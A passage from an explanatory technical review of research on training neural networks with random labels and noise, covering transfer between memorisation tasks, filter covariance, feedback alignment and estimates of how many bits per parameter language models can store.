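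When the pretraining labels came from five categories, the network learned the second set faster than one starting from scratch, whether the second labels were true or random. With 50 categories and slightly larger initial weights, it learned more slowly. In both cases, a pretrained network then trained on true labels was less accurate on held-out images than one trained from scratch.

### Covariance and principal components

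Maennel and colleagues trace the speed-up to a statistical match between the weights and the images. They start with the first layer, where a filter takes a small patch of the image, often 3 by 3 pixels in three colours (27 numbers). It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

The covariance of two numbers is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise and fall together, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph do. A covariance matrix lists the covariances of all pairs, with each number's own variance on the diagonal. Suppose that a patch has only two pixels, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their covariance is 0.9:

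| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Pixel 2 | 0.9 | 1 |

Most of the variation is along the direction (1, 1)/√2, where both pixels brighten together. The variance is 1.9 in this direction but only 0.1 along (1, −1)/√2, where one pixel brightens as the other darkens. The data are uncorrelated along these two perpendicular directions, which are called the principal components. They are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues. For 5-by-5 patches of CIFAR-10 photographs, the variance is 12.3 along the first principal component, 1.45 along the second and less than 0.1 along the twelfth.

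A filter is also a list of numbers, so a large set of filters has a covariance matrix too. Maennel and colleagues call the filters aligned with the data if the principal components of the patches are also principal components of the filters, even if the variances along them differ. Newly initialised filters are trivially aligned, because they vary equally in all directions and any direction can serve as a principal component. According to the theorem, training can stretch or shrink the spread of the filters along the principal components of the patches, but on average it cannot favour any other directions.

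### Why training on random labels preserves the alignment

The proof uses symmetry, and the two-pixel patch is enough to show how it works.

1. Imagine two training runs. The second is a copy of the first, except that the two pixels have changed places in every image and the two weights have changed places in every filter. A filter's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which is the same in both runs. The later layers therefore receive the same numbers, and the loss is the same.
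2. Gradient descent then makes the same updates in both runs, with the two first-layer weights swapped. After any number of steps, the filters in the second run are swapped copies of those in the first.
3. The second run was just as likely to happen as the first. Swapping the pixels leaves the distribution of the images unchanged, swapping the weights leaves the distribution of the initial filters unchanged, and the labels never depended on the images. The trained filters therefore have the same distribution as their swapped copies.
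4. Write s for a filter's component along (1, 1)/√2 and d for its component along (1, −1)/√2. Swapping the weights keeps s and turns d into −d. The average of s × d must therefore equal its own negative, so it is zero. The filters are uncorrelated along the principal components of the images, which makes those directions principal components of the filters as well.

With more pixels, the same argument applies to a reflection along each principal component. The third step depends on the labels being random. With true labels, a transformed image might no longer match its label, and the second run would not be as likely as the first.

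The theorem assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and, for convolutional layers, that patches are independent and don't overlap. Photographs don't meet these assumptions. The result also describes an average over many training runs, or a single run of an infinitely wide network. Maennel and colleagues therefore checked it on 70 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The leading principal components of the filters closely resembled those of the image patches, or mixtures of two of them, although the resemblance wasn't visible in individual filters. First-layer filters trained on true labels were also nearly aligned, probably because a small patch carries little information about what the photograph shows.

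The theorem doesn't determine how much training stretches each direction. In the experiments, the filters' spread was larger in directions where the data had more spread, except that it fell for the directions in which the data varied most. Maennel and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that training moves weights faster along high-variance directions but has to compensate when one direction would dominate the others.

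To test whether covariance explains the speed-up, they threw away the pretrained filters of a small network with one convolutional layer and drew new ones from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. The new filters reproduced the speed-up to within measurement error.

They then calculated the filters of a network with three convolutional layers from the images alone, one layer at a time, without pretraining on random labels. After 100 training steps on true labels, this network classified 40 percent of test images correctly, compared with 31 percent for a network with ordinary random filters. After 1,000 steps, the scores were closer, at 56 and 53 percent. The calculated filters worked as well as three layers pretrained on random labels. For these small networks, the useful part of pretraining was therefore a statistical summary of the images that can be computed without labels.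 *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* (2022) applies a related method to networks trained in the ordinary way. It draws a new network's filters from the distribution of a trained network's filters.

### Later layers can cancel the benefit

A reviewer of *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* noted that its formal analysis covers only the first layer and leaves open how alignment trades off against what happens in later layers. Those later layers seem to be responsible when pretraining slows learning. VGG16 uses ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive. In the runs where pretraining did harm, activity in the later layers dropped sharply as soon as the second task began, and many units stopped responding to most images. A unit that outputs zero for every image gets no gradient, so training can't easily reactivate it,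 and the network has less capacity for the new task. Making the network wider reduced the harm.

Other evidence puts memorisation in the later layers. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attached an extra layer to a network and trained it to predict a random label assigned to each training image. The extra layer could recover almost none of these labels from the output of the network's first layer, but it recovered many from later layers, reaching about 70 percent by the end of training, even when the network itself had trained only on true labels.

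Maennel and colleagues trained more than 3,000 networks and found that pretraining on random labels very often sped up later training and rarely slowed it down. But they did not rescale the weights of one architecture, ResNet18, because they saw no obvious way to do so without changing its predictions. In one of their two sets of experiments on ImageNet, only ResNet18 benefited, as one would expect if the gain there came from larger weights.

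### Trading one epoch for another

Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, measured how much time pretraining saves on a second task, which was always to memorise random labels. They trained a network with six convolutional layers and a final fully connected layer on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, without data augmentation or weight decay. Training accuracy on the second task follows an S-shaped curve from chance to 100 percent. They fitted a smooth curve to it and recorded the inflection point, t₀, when accuracy rises fastest. They saved the network at many points during pretraining, started the second task from each saved copy, and looked at how t₀ changed. They measured time in epochs, or passes through the training set.

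| Pretraining data | Effect on the time needed to memorise random labels |
|---|---|
| The same photographs with different random labels | After about 5 epochs, each further epoch saves about one |
| Other photographs with random labels | Each further epoch saves slightly more than one |
| Random pixels with random labels | A large saving in the first few epochs, then a plateau and a slight loss |
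| Photographs with labels redrawn every epoch | Slower than with no pretraining |
| Random pixels redrawn every epoch | A smaller saving, but still a saving |

The one-for-one exchange is odd because the old labels are useless for the second task, and wrong when the photographs are the same. Suppose a network needs 40 epochs to reach t₀ from scratch. If each epoch of pretraining saved exactly one epoch later, 20 epochs on one set of labels would leave 20 to go on another, as though the labels had never changed. Most of the time a network spends memorising its first set of random labels must therefore go into changes that help it memorise any set. This fits the idea of a memorisation infrastructure and quantifies its benefit.

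Pretraining on random pixels worked even better for a while. Yu and Guth gave each pixel an independent random colour, so the images contained no edges, textures or objects. Over a range of pretraining lengths, each epoch on these images saved more than one epoch of training on photographs with random labels. The network therefore memorised the labels in fewer total epochs when it spent the first few on noise.

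The two experiments with redrawn data separate the effect of memorising examples from the other effects of pretraining. In one, the labels of the same photographs change every epoch, so the network learns to call an image a frog and then has to learn to call it a truck. Yu and Guth think these conflicts explain why pretraining stops helping. In the other, the images are static and are themselves redrawn, so no image repeats and no such conflict arises. The network has nothing to memorise, and its accuracy stays at chance however long pretraining lasts, but its weights still change in a way that helps later.

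### Which weights carry the benefit

The network has three kinds of trained weights: the convolutional weights, the final layer's weights, and the scaling and shifting weights of batch normalisation. Yu and Guth kept one kind from the pretrained network, reset the other two to their initial values, and trained on the second task. Keeping either the convolutional weights or the final layer's weights preserved a substantial part of the benefit of pretraining, while keeping the batch normalisation weights preserved almost none.

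The final layer had grown enormously during pretraining, while the others had hardly changed in size:

| Weights | Growth in norm after 45 epochs of random labels | Growth in norm after 15 epochs of random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 1.05 times | 1.01 times |
| Convolutional layers | 1.14 times | 1.19 times |
| Final layer | 23.70 times | 14.40 times |

Yu and Guth then rescaled the retained weights to their initial norm. After random-label pretraining, the final layer's benefit disappeared completely, so it had come from the size of the weights, not their pattern. The convolutional layers' benefit hardly changed. After random-pixel pretraining, the final layer's benefit almost disappeared and the convolutional layers' benefit weakened, so size explains part of the convolutional effect there. Without this control, one could easily have mistaken the effect of larger weights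 in a single layer for knowledge about images. Maennel and colleagues avoided that mistake by replacing the final layer.

To see whether covariance explains the rest, Yu and Guth split each convolutional layer into two parts. Write its weights as a matrix W with one row for each of its n filters. Any such matrix is a product, W = USVᵀ, known as its singular value decomposition. V contains the directions in which the filters vary, S contains the amount of variation along each, and U determines how the individual filters combine them. The covariance, computed without subtracting the mean, is

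C = WᵀW/n = VS²Vᵀ/n,

so it depends on S and V but not on U. They replaced one part or the other with its value from before pretraining. Changing a layer also changes the inputs to the next layer, so they rotated the next layer's weights to compensate.

Resetting S and V while keeping U eliminated the benefit, but resetting only U preserved some of it. Over roughly the first ten epochs of pretraining, the covariance alone helped more than the complete convolutional weights. After that, its contribution levelled off, while the complete weights continued to save time. The pattern was the same for random labels and random pixels. Covariance is therefore part of what the convolutional layers acquire, but longer pretraining adds something else that nobody has yet identified.

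### What this leaves of the 2020 explanation

According to Maennel and colleagues, the first layer learns the principal components of the images, which helps because the second task uses images of the same kind. Random pixels have no such components. Their colours are independent and equally variable, so patches vary equally in every direction, and their covariance is very different from that of photographs. Pretraining on random pixels still helps with photographs, so some of the benefit must have another source.

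This doesn't contradict the theorem. If the theorem holds approximately for uniformly distributed pixels, training on static should leave the first layer's filters varying about equally in every direction. The covariance that helped Yu and Guth's network would then have to be mostly in deeper layers, where even noise becomes correlated after passing through overlapping filters. The two studies also used different networks. In the 2020 study, the learned covariance reproduced the whole benefit in a network with one convolutional layer, and there may be more to acquire in a network with six.

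Yu and Guth tested one architecture on one collection of photographs, and they measured only how quickly a network memorises. Their results don't show that a few epochs of training on random pixels would help a network recognise what is in new photographs, or even that it would learn true labels faster. Learning visual features from noise images that have some structure is a separate line of research.

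*Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026), a companion study, suggests that much of the early training needed to memorise a dataset doesn't depend on the data. Attri and Guth trained networks on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and counted how many times each image had to appear before training accuracy reached 95 percent. For n images, this count was close to a + b/n. The value of a was about 10 for true labels, 35 for random labels and 29 for random pixels, but b was nearly the same in all three cases, between 72,000 and 78,000. With random labels, the formula gives about 59 appearances per image in the smallest set and 36 in the largest, even though the extra images contain no information about each other's labels.

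Multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of image presentations, an + b. One can read b as a fixed initial stage of training, about 75,000 presentations or 600 weight updates, that a network needs once however many images it has to learn. Pretraining could complete this shared stage in advance. Attri and Guth say that the mechanism is unknown, and the advantage of larger sets depends on the training settings. For random pixels, the advantage disappeared in the larger sets when they increased the batch size and learning rate in step with the number of images.

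They also trained 20 networks on the same random labels, starting from different initial weights. All of them fitted the training images almost perfectly. As training went on, their predictions on new images became more confident but also disagreed more with one another. For any test image, a network was equally likely to predict any of the ten labels, depending on its initial weights. Pretraining on random labels can still pass on useful weights.

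### Altered copies that share a label

Maennel and colleagues left out data augmentation because it gives the network a weak form of supervision. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) used it in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, and their networks learned far more about the images. They assigned each training image a random label, then at every step cropped, flipped or recoloured the image and blended pairs of images.

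To find out what the network had learned, they removed its last few layers and compared images by the remaining activations. They classified each test image by the true labels of the 20 most similar training images. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly this way for ResNet18.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 40.6 | 16.6 | 4.6 |
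| Random labels | 12.4 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Random labels with augmentation | 76.2 | 42.7 | 33.4 |
| True labels | 83.6 | 50.5 | 38.3 |
| True labels with augmentation | 91.3 | 68.2 | 46.6 |

Without augmentation, training on random labels made the activations much worse than those of an untrained network. Most of the damage was in the later layers, and accuracy at the earliest point measured fell only from 36.9 to 34.3 percent. This is compatible with the speed-ups in other studies, since a network can start its second task with useful early layers even if its later layers are damaged.

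With augmentation, the network still memorised every random label, but it did so in its last few layers, while the earlier layers learned to group images by their content. Neither the loss nor the quality of the activations improved for about 3,000 epochs, and then both improved quickly.

Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A network can store 50,000 arbitrary labels, but it can't store a separate answer for every possible crop and recolouring of 50,000 images. It can fit the labels only by treating altered copies of an image as the same, which requires ignoring position and exact colour. Ignoring these also helps it recognise objects such as frogs. In their measurements, the activations for altered copies of the same image became more alike, about as much as in a network trained on augmented images with true labels.

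The experimenters supplied this information when they chose the alterations. The random labels are still independent of what the photographs show, but the label of one copy now predicts the label of another, so the data as a whole are no longer structureless. In a control experiment, the team replaced each image with 50 different photographs from the same true category, instead of altered copies, and gave all 50 the same random label. With 1,000 starting images, accuracy was 12.4 percent, compared with 54.7 percent for ordinary augmentation. Sharing a true category was therefore not enough, and the copies also had to resemble each other closely for the network to find what they had in common despite the random labels.

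### Altered copies with different labels

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random portion of the pixels in each copy, and gave every copy its own random label. To fit these data, a network must give different answers to nearly identical images. They trained networks to memorise the data as fully as the architecture allowed, then trained the same networks on the original images with true labels.

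The networks went on to fit the true labels as fast as networks that started from random weights, but the solutions they found were much worse. These are the test accuracies of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Method used for the true labels | From random weights | After random-label pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| With data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
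| With weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| With momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| With all three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Training accuracy was essentially 100 percent in every case. The two networks in the first row fit the same true labels, but their accuracy on new images differs by 29 percentage points only because they started from different weights. Liu and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's bias toward simple solutions is too weak to overcome bad starting weights. This matters for the argument that large networks generalise because training favours simple functions, since that bias depends on where training begins, at least with plain gradient descent.

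With plain gradient descent, the pretrained network's weights also moved much less. The distance they moved, divided by the size of the final weights, was about 0.2, compared with 0.95 from a random start. The network seems to have changed its old solution just enough to fit the new labels. With all three additions, this ratio rose to 12.4. For it to be that high, the starting weights must have been more than eleven times as large as the final ones, so much of the distance came from the weights shrinking.

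Liu and colleagues attribute the recovery mostly to regularisation. That fits augmentation and weight decay, but momentum, which isn't usually counted as a regulariser, helped most when used alone. Momentum adds part of the previous updates to each new one, so steps in a consistent direction become longer. Longer steps might be enough to get a network away from a bad start, and Liu and colleagues mention that a very large learning rate might do the same. Either way, standard training methods removed the damage.

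Many rounds of relabelling may do harm that a single round doesn't. Networks that learn one task after another often become worse at learning, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. According to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), the most studied test for it is to repeatedly relabel images at random. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025), for example, uses a sequence of 100 such tasks with 1,200 images each. *Local Redundancy* (2026) uses how well a network can still fit random labels to predict how well it will learn later tasks. Over thousands of image classification tasks, this predicted later accuracy better than the size of the weights or the share of inactive units did.

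### Noise before data in a network with fixed feedback

Pretraining on noise can also prepare a network to learn by feedback alignment, an alternative to the standard training algorithm, backpropagation. Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error by sending the error backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards. Neuroscientists doubt that brains can do this, because a neuron would need information about the strength of connections further along. Feedback alignment instead sends the error back through a separate set of random weights that never change. If δ is the error at one layer, W the forward weights leading to it and B the fixed feedback weights, backpropagation passes back Wᵀδ and feedback alignment passes back Bδ. Both then multiply the result by the slope of each unit's response. Feedback alignment works because training gradually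 makes Wᵀ resemble B, but it usually learns more slowly than backpropagation and ends up less accurate.

Cheon, Lee and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with Random Noise for Fast and Robust Learning without Weight Transport*, trained such networks on noise first. At each step they drew new Gaussian inputs and new random labels. Before this training, the forward and feedback weights of a typical unit were at about 90 degrees to each other, meaning that they were unrelated. The angle fell steadily during noise training. When the networks then trained on real images, they learned faster and became almost as accurate as networks trained by backpropagation. For networks with two layers, the test accuracies in percent were:

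| Data | Feedback alignment | Feedback alignment after noise | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.26 | 97.76 | 97.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.54 | 53.58 | 54.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.17 | 24.45 | 24.55 |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 36.21 | 41.01 | 42.72 |

In this case the network picked up a regularity from its own feedback weights, which are random but fixed, so training can learn from them even when the inputs and labels have no structure. Noise training brought the network's other weights closer to the feedback weights only when it came before training on real data. It also lowered the effective rank of the weights, a measure of how many independent directions they use, and the pretrained networks had a smaller gap between training and test error. Cheon and colleagues suggest that noise steers the network towards simpler solutions.

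Cheon and colleagues compare this pretraining to the developing brain, where neurons fire spontaneously before birth, without sensory input. Disrupting this activity can cause lasting defects. In their view, the brain may use it to prepare its connections for learning, which would help explain how newborn animals learn from so little experience. The simulations show such a mechanism could work, but they are weak evidence that brains use it, because the artificial networks received a random target label with each noise input, and it isn't clear what would serve as the label before birth. The experiments also covered only simple feedforward networks, and Cheon and colleagues say convolutional networks need further study.

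The loss fell during noise training even though the labels could not be predicted from the inputs. An untrained network gives some labels much higher probabilities than others, and it can lower its loss on random labels by making the probabilities equal. The networks did this, and their output probabilities ended close to chance. *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (Cheon and Paik, 2024) argues that the usual random initialisation is one cause of overconfidence in trained networks, and proposes noise training as a remedy.

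## Random strings as a measure of how much a language model can store

A network that has memorised random labels must hold information about them in its weights, and because the labels follow no pattern, researchers can count that information in bits. This is easier with language models because they assign a probability to every string. *How much can language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random strings to estimate that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). Other studies have measured from 0.5 to almost 4 bits, depending on the network, how long it was trained and what counts as stored.

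### Cover's count

Using random labels to measure capacity is an old idea. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many labellings a single linear unit can fit. The unit multiplies each of N inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the sum is positive. There are 2ᵖ ways to label p points yes or no. If the points don't line up in some special way, the number of labellings the unit can produce is

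C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)].

When p is no larger than N, this equals 2ᵖ, so the unit can fit any labels. When p is 2N, the sum contains exactly half of the binomial coefficients, so the unit can fit half of all labellings. The fraction it can fit drops sharply around that point. By an approximation in the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a unit with 100 weights can fit 99.998 percent of the labellings of 150 points, but only 0.08 percent of the labellings of 250 points. A large linear unit can therefore store about two random yes-or-no labels per weight, or 2 bits per parameter.

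Nobody has an equally exact count for transformers, the networks that most language models use, so researchers have to train them and measure what they store.

### From probabilities to stored bits

A language model reads a string x one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or some other symbol) and gives a probability to each possible next token. The probability of the whole string, p(x), is the product of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that occur. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression technique, can use these probabilities to write the string in almost exactly log₂ 1/p(x) bits, so the better the model predicts a string, the more the string can be compressed.

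Good compression of a training text doesn't prove that the model memorised it. A model that has learned English and some geography can finish a sentence about the capital of France without ever having seen that sentence. Morris and colleagues therefore split what a model contains about its training data into two parts. Let X be the data, Θ the process that generates such data, and Θ̂ the trained model. The total information is H(X) − H(X | Θ̂), the amount by which knowing the model reduces uncertainty about the data. Unintended memorisation is

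H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂),

which is how much the model reveals about the data to someone who already knows the process. The rest of the total is generalisation.

These quantities are averages over many possible datasets and models, and an experimenter usually has one of each. For a single string, Morris and colleagues start from the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute that length in general, so they use code lengths from models instead. If p_ref(x) is the string's probability under a reference model that represents the process, and p(x) its probability under the trained model, the memorised bits are

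m(x) = max(0, log₂ 1/p_ref(x) − log₂ 1/p(x)).

With random strings, the experimenter knows the process exactly and needs no approximate reference. The measurement then has five steps:

1. Draw strings of 64 tokens, choosing each token uniformly from a set of 2,048. Each token costs log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each string contains 704 bits.
2. Train a model on n of these strings. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps.
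3. Compute the code length of each training string under the model and subtract it from 704. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the code takes 64 bits, and the model has stored 640 bits of the string.
4. Add up the stored bits over the training set.
5. Repeat with larger training sets until the total stops rising. That plateau is the model's capacity.

One random string doesn't help to predict another, so the model can only get below 704 bits by storing information about the string itself. It is unlikely to save many bits by luck, because the probability of saving t or more bits on a random string it has never seen is at most 2⁻ᵗ. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) used the same method and scored 1,024 unseen strings as a check. On its small models, the average was less than 0.25 memorised bits per unseen string.

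### About 3.6 bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, and used small ones to measure capacity. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in bfloat16, which uses 16 bits for each number, and 3.83 in float32, which uses 32. Doubling the precision increased capacity by only about 9 percent, and most of the bits in a weight store no information about the training set.

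One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25.1 million bits (roughly 3 megabytes), equivalent to about 35,700 random strings. A model of this size could store all of a training set of 10,000 strings, which contains only 7 million bits. With 100,000 strings, or 70.4 million bits, it would still store about 25 million bits, an average of 251 per string.

A model that has memorised 35,700 strings perfectly still can't save all 704 bits of a string, because specifying which string comes next takes about 15 bits.

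### Real text and double descent

Morris and colleagues then repeated the measurement on web text. Nobody knows the true process that generates text, so they substituted a reference model trained on much more text. With small datasets, the models memorised until they reached roughly the capacity found with random strings. With larger ones, unintended memorisation fell instead of levelling off, because the models increasingly predicted the text from general patterns.

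Their models also showed double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the model or dataset grows. The second fall began roughly when the dataset's information exceeded the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with enough capacity can store each text separately, but that once its capacity is full, it can reduce its training error further only by using patterns that many texts share, which also help with new text.

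This may explain the peak in their experiments, but *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Ordinary training choices, such as stopping early, can remove it.

Networks can also generalise while they have plenty of room left. The image classifiers of Arpit and colleagues learned shared patterns before they fitted noise, although they could have memorised everything. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found something similar in small transformers that learned division modulo a prime number. They were studying grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on held-out ones. (Morris and colleagues had at first used this word for the change they saw at capacity, but the 2026 version of their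 abstract omits it.)

Song and Ye trained models on 6,328 division problems modulo the prime 113, half of all the possible ones. Memorising that many random answers would take about 43,300 bits. Many models with more capacity than this still generalised without a delay, because they learned the rule for division faster than they could have memorised an equal amount of random data. Grokking, in which a model memorises first and generalises later, began at around the model size where memorising became faster than learning the rule, although this comparison overestimated the size needed for grokking by about 48 percent. Generalisation therefore does not require a shortage of capacity, at least when the data follow such a simple rule.

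Capacity also affects privacy. Morris and colleagues used it to predict the success of membership inference, the task of telling whether a particular text was in the training set. The task becomes harder as the dataset grows relative to capacity, because the model stores less about each text on average.

### Why other studies get other numbers

For this comparison, Song and Ye measured the capacity of their own networks and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. These networks had between about 5,600 and 20,700 parameters. Each example was four random tokens followed by a random label, and only the label counted. They trained with dropout and strong weight decay, both of which can hinder memorisation, for at most 5,000 passes through the data. Their score also has no floor at zero, so a confident wrong answer subtracts from the total. It isn't clear how much each of these differences from the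 earlier study contributes to the low figure.

Training time alone could make a large difference. Song and Ye found that the number of passes needed to memorise random labels depends mainly on f, the information in the dataset divided by the model's estimated capacity:

passes ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 f).

Filling a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes, and filling half takes about 3,100. The formula was fitted only up to f = 0.51, but if memorising slows down this much, an experiment with a fixed amount of training can easily stop before the network is full.

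Tan and colleagues measured the effect of training time directly. They trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model, on random strings. The model was a transformer with 2.2 million parameters, and for comparison they also trained the whole transformer on random strings. The last three columns give bits per trained parameter.

| Weights trained | Number | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
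|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| Large adapter, attention and MLP | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| Small adapter, MLP only | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| Small adapter, attention only | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |

The whole model ended close to the 3.83 bits that Morris and colleagues found in float32. All the figures were still rising slowly at the end, so they are lower bounds. The two small adapters have their weights in different parts of the transformer, which alternates between attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. With nearly the same number of weights, the MLP adapter stored 1.5 times as much as the attention adapter.

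The frozen part of a network can also limit storage for reasons largely unrelated to what it has learned. A large adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on a frozen model with random weights, compared with 2.80 on a model pretrained on Wikipedia text. The random model's outputs were so small that it could not give any token a probability above about 2 percent, which saves at most about half of a token's 11 bits. When Tan and colleagues added one trainable number that multiplied all the outputs, storage rose to 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained one, so the adapter did not need pretrained features to store this much.

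Experiments with facts give figures of around 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, report that language models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter is rounded to 8 bits. That figure assumes about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and it falls to about 1 bit with 100 exposures. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained small transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, each linking two entities by a relation. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures and searched widely for good training settings. For each dataset, they looked for the narrowest network that could recall every fact. On datasets of 1,560 facts or more, that network stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

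Basareh and colleagues emphasise a different result, that the number of facts a network can memorise grows exponentially with its width. This result depended on the tuning, since the necessary width grew much faster when they adjusted only the learning rate and batch size. It also depends on which weights one counts, because every entity had its own row of weights in a table at the network's input. In the largest experiment, this table held 99 percent of the parameters. With the table included, bits per parameter levelled off at about 2.

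In theory, a transformer could store much more per parameter. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer can memorise N labelled sequences with a number of parameters that grows only about as fast as √N. Its weights would have to become more precise as N grows, since a 16-bit weight cannot hold more than 16 bits. The measured capacities are therefore what gradient descent achieved in these experiments, and the architecture may allow more.

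Estimates of storage also depend on how storage is defined. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) counts a random string of 100 bits as memorised if the model predicts at least 90 percent of its bits correctly. A string just below the threshold adds nothing to the total, even if the model has stored a good deal about it. By this measure, the paper's one-layer models stored about 0.5 bits per parameter and its 12-layer models about 1.

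| Study | Training data | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of 64 tokens | Bits saved on the string | 3.51–3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random strings of 64 tokens | Bits saved on the string | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters on the small model | Random strings of 64 tokens | Bits saved on the string | 2.0–3.4 |
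| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | Facts, if the model recalls them all | 2.04–2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | Bits of factual knowledge | 2 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random strings of 100 bits | Strings predicted with 90 percent accuracy | 0.5–1 |
| Song and Ye | Random tokens with random labels | Bits saved on the label | 0.785 |

All of these studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, at least over part of the range they tested. The constant depends on the network, the training method and the measure, so 3.6 bits per parameter is not a universal property of neural networks.

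### Learning that the tokens are random

Tan and colleagues also trained adapters on larger pretrained models, including Qwen2.5-0.5B. Before adapter training, encoding a random string of 64 tokens with this model took an average of 1,068 bits, compared with 704 for a uniform guess over the 2,048 tokens in use. Because the model had been pretrained on real text, it gave high probabilities to the wrong continuations.

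They then trained an adapter on 6,400 random strings, several times more than it could hold. The model's loss was at least 704 bits on every training string, so the measured storage was zero. But its average loss on random strings it had never seen fell from 1,068 to about 840 bits, or from 16.7 to 13.1 bits per token. The lowest possible average is 11 bits per token.

The model improved on examples outside its training set, so it generalised. The adapter had partly learned that each of the 2,048 tokens is equally likely whatever came before. That short description accounts for the small epiplexity of random data.

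The adapter still did not beat chance on unseen random data. The pretrained model started much worse than chance, and training moved it towards chance by weakening learned patterns that did not hold for these strings. Training on noise had a similar effect on the image networks of Cheon and colleagues. A model that started with uniform predictions could not have improved on unseen strings.

The formal split handles this case correctly because its reference is the true source, so a saving between 1,068 and 704 bits does not count as memorisation. However, the adapter may have stored something about individual strings even when the measure is zero. If a training string took 800 bits to encode and an unseen one took 840, the adapter would probably hold about 40 bits of information on the training string, but the measure would miss them because 800 is still above 704. Tan and colleagues acknowledge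 this limitation, which is partly why they treat their capacity estimates as lower bounds.

### Getting better at memorising

Random strings can also make a transformer faster at memorising other random strings. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 100,000 strings of random bits, some of which appeared much more often than others. The models usually memorised the rare strings later in training, but after fewer presentations. In the 12-layer models, a string 100 times rarer than another needed only about one twenty-fifth as many presentations.

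After 40,000 training steps, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings with new ones. Accuracy dropped to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after a single presentation. Image networks show a similar gain when they memorise a second set of random labels. Nguyen and colleagues could investigate the source of the gain in the one-layer transformers.

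By the end of training, a model had forgotten the first set of strings. When the researchers restored its MLP weights from before the switch but kept the newer attention weights, it again predicted the first set better than chance. The MLP had therefore stored information about particular strings that the newer attention weights could still use. This is consistent with the experiments of Tan and colleagues, in which MLP adapters had a larger capacity.

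The attention layer had learned a way of processing strings that also worked for new ones. Each of its parts took information from a fixed set of positions, so the MLP received a consistent description of a string as more of it arrived. Early in training, a linear probe on the attention layer's output could distinguish 1,000 new strings with more than 80 percent accuracy, while a probe on the MLP's output stayed well below 50 percent. This skill depends on the format of the task rather than on any individual string. The strings have a fixed length and come up repeatedly, and the first part of each is enough to identify the rest.

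To test whether this way of reading helps with memorising, Nguyen and colleagues copied the one-layer models at many points in training, froze the attention weights and trained only the MLP on new strings. The copies reached higher accuracy when the probe could separate strings better. Accuracy and separation both improved during training, so other changes may also contribute, such as growth in the weights, which explained part of the gain in image networks. When they set the attention weights to zero throughout training, the models failed to memorise even the original strings.

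## Random labels as a check on claims about what a network has learned

Researchers also use structureless data to test their methods. Suppose a method for looking inside networks produces a convincing explanation of how a classifier tells frogs from ships. If it produces much the same explanation for a classifier trained on random labels, where there was no true link between pictures and categories to learn, the explanation isn't evidence that the first classifier learned such a link.

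### Explanation maps after training on permuted labels

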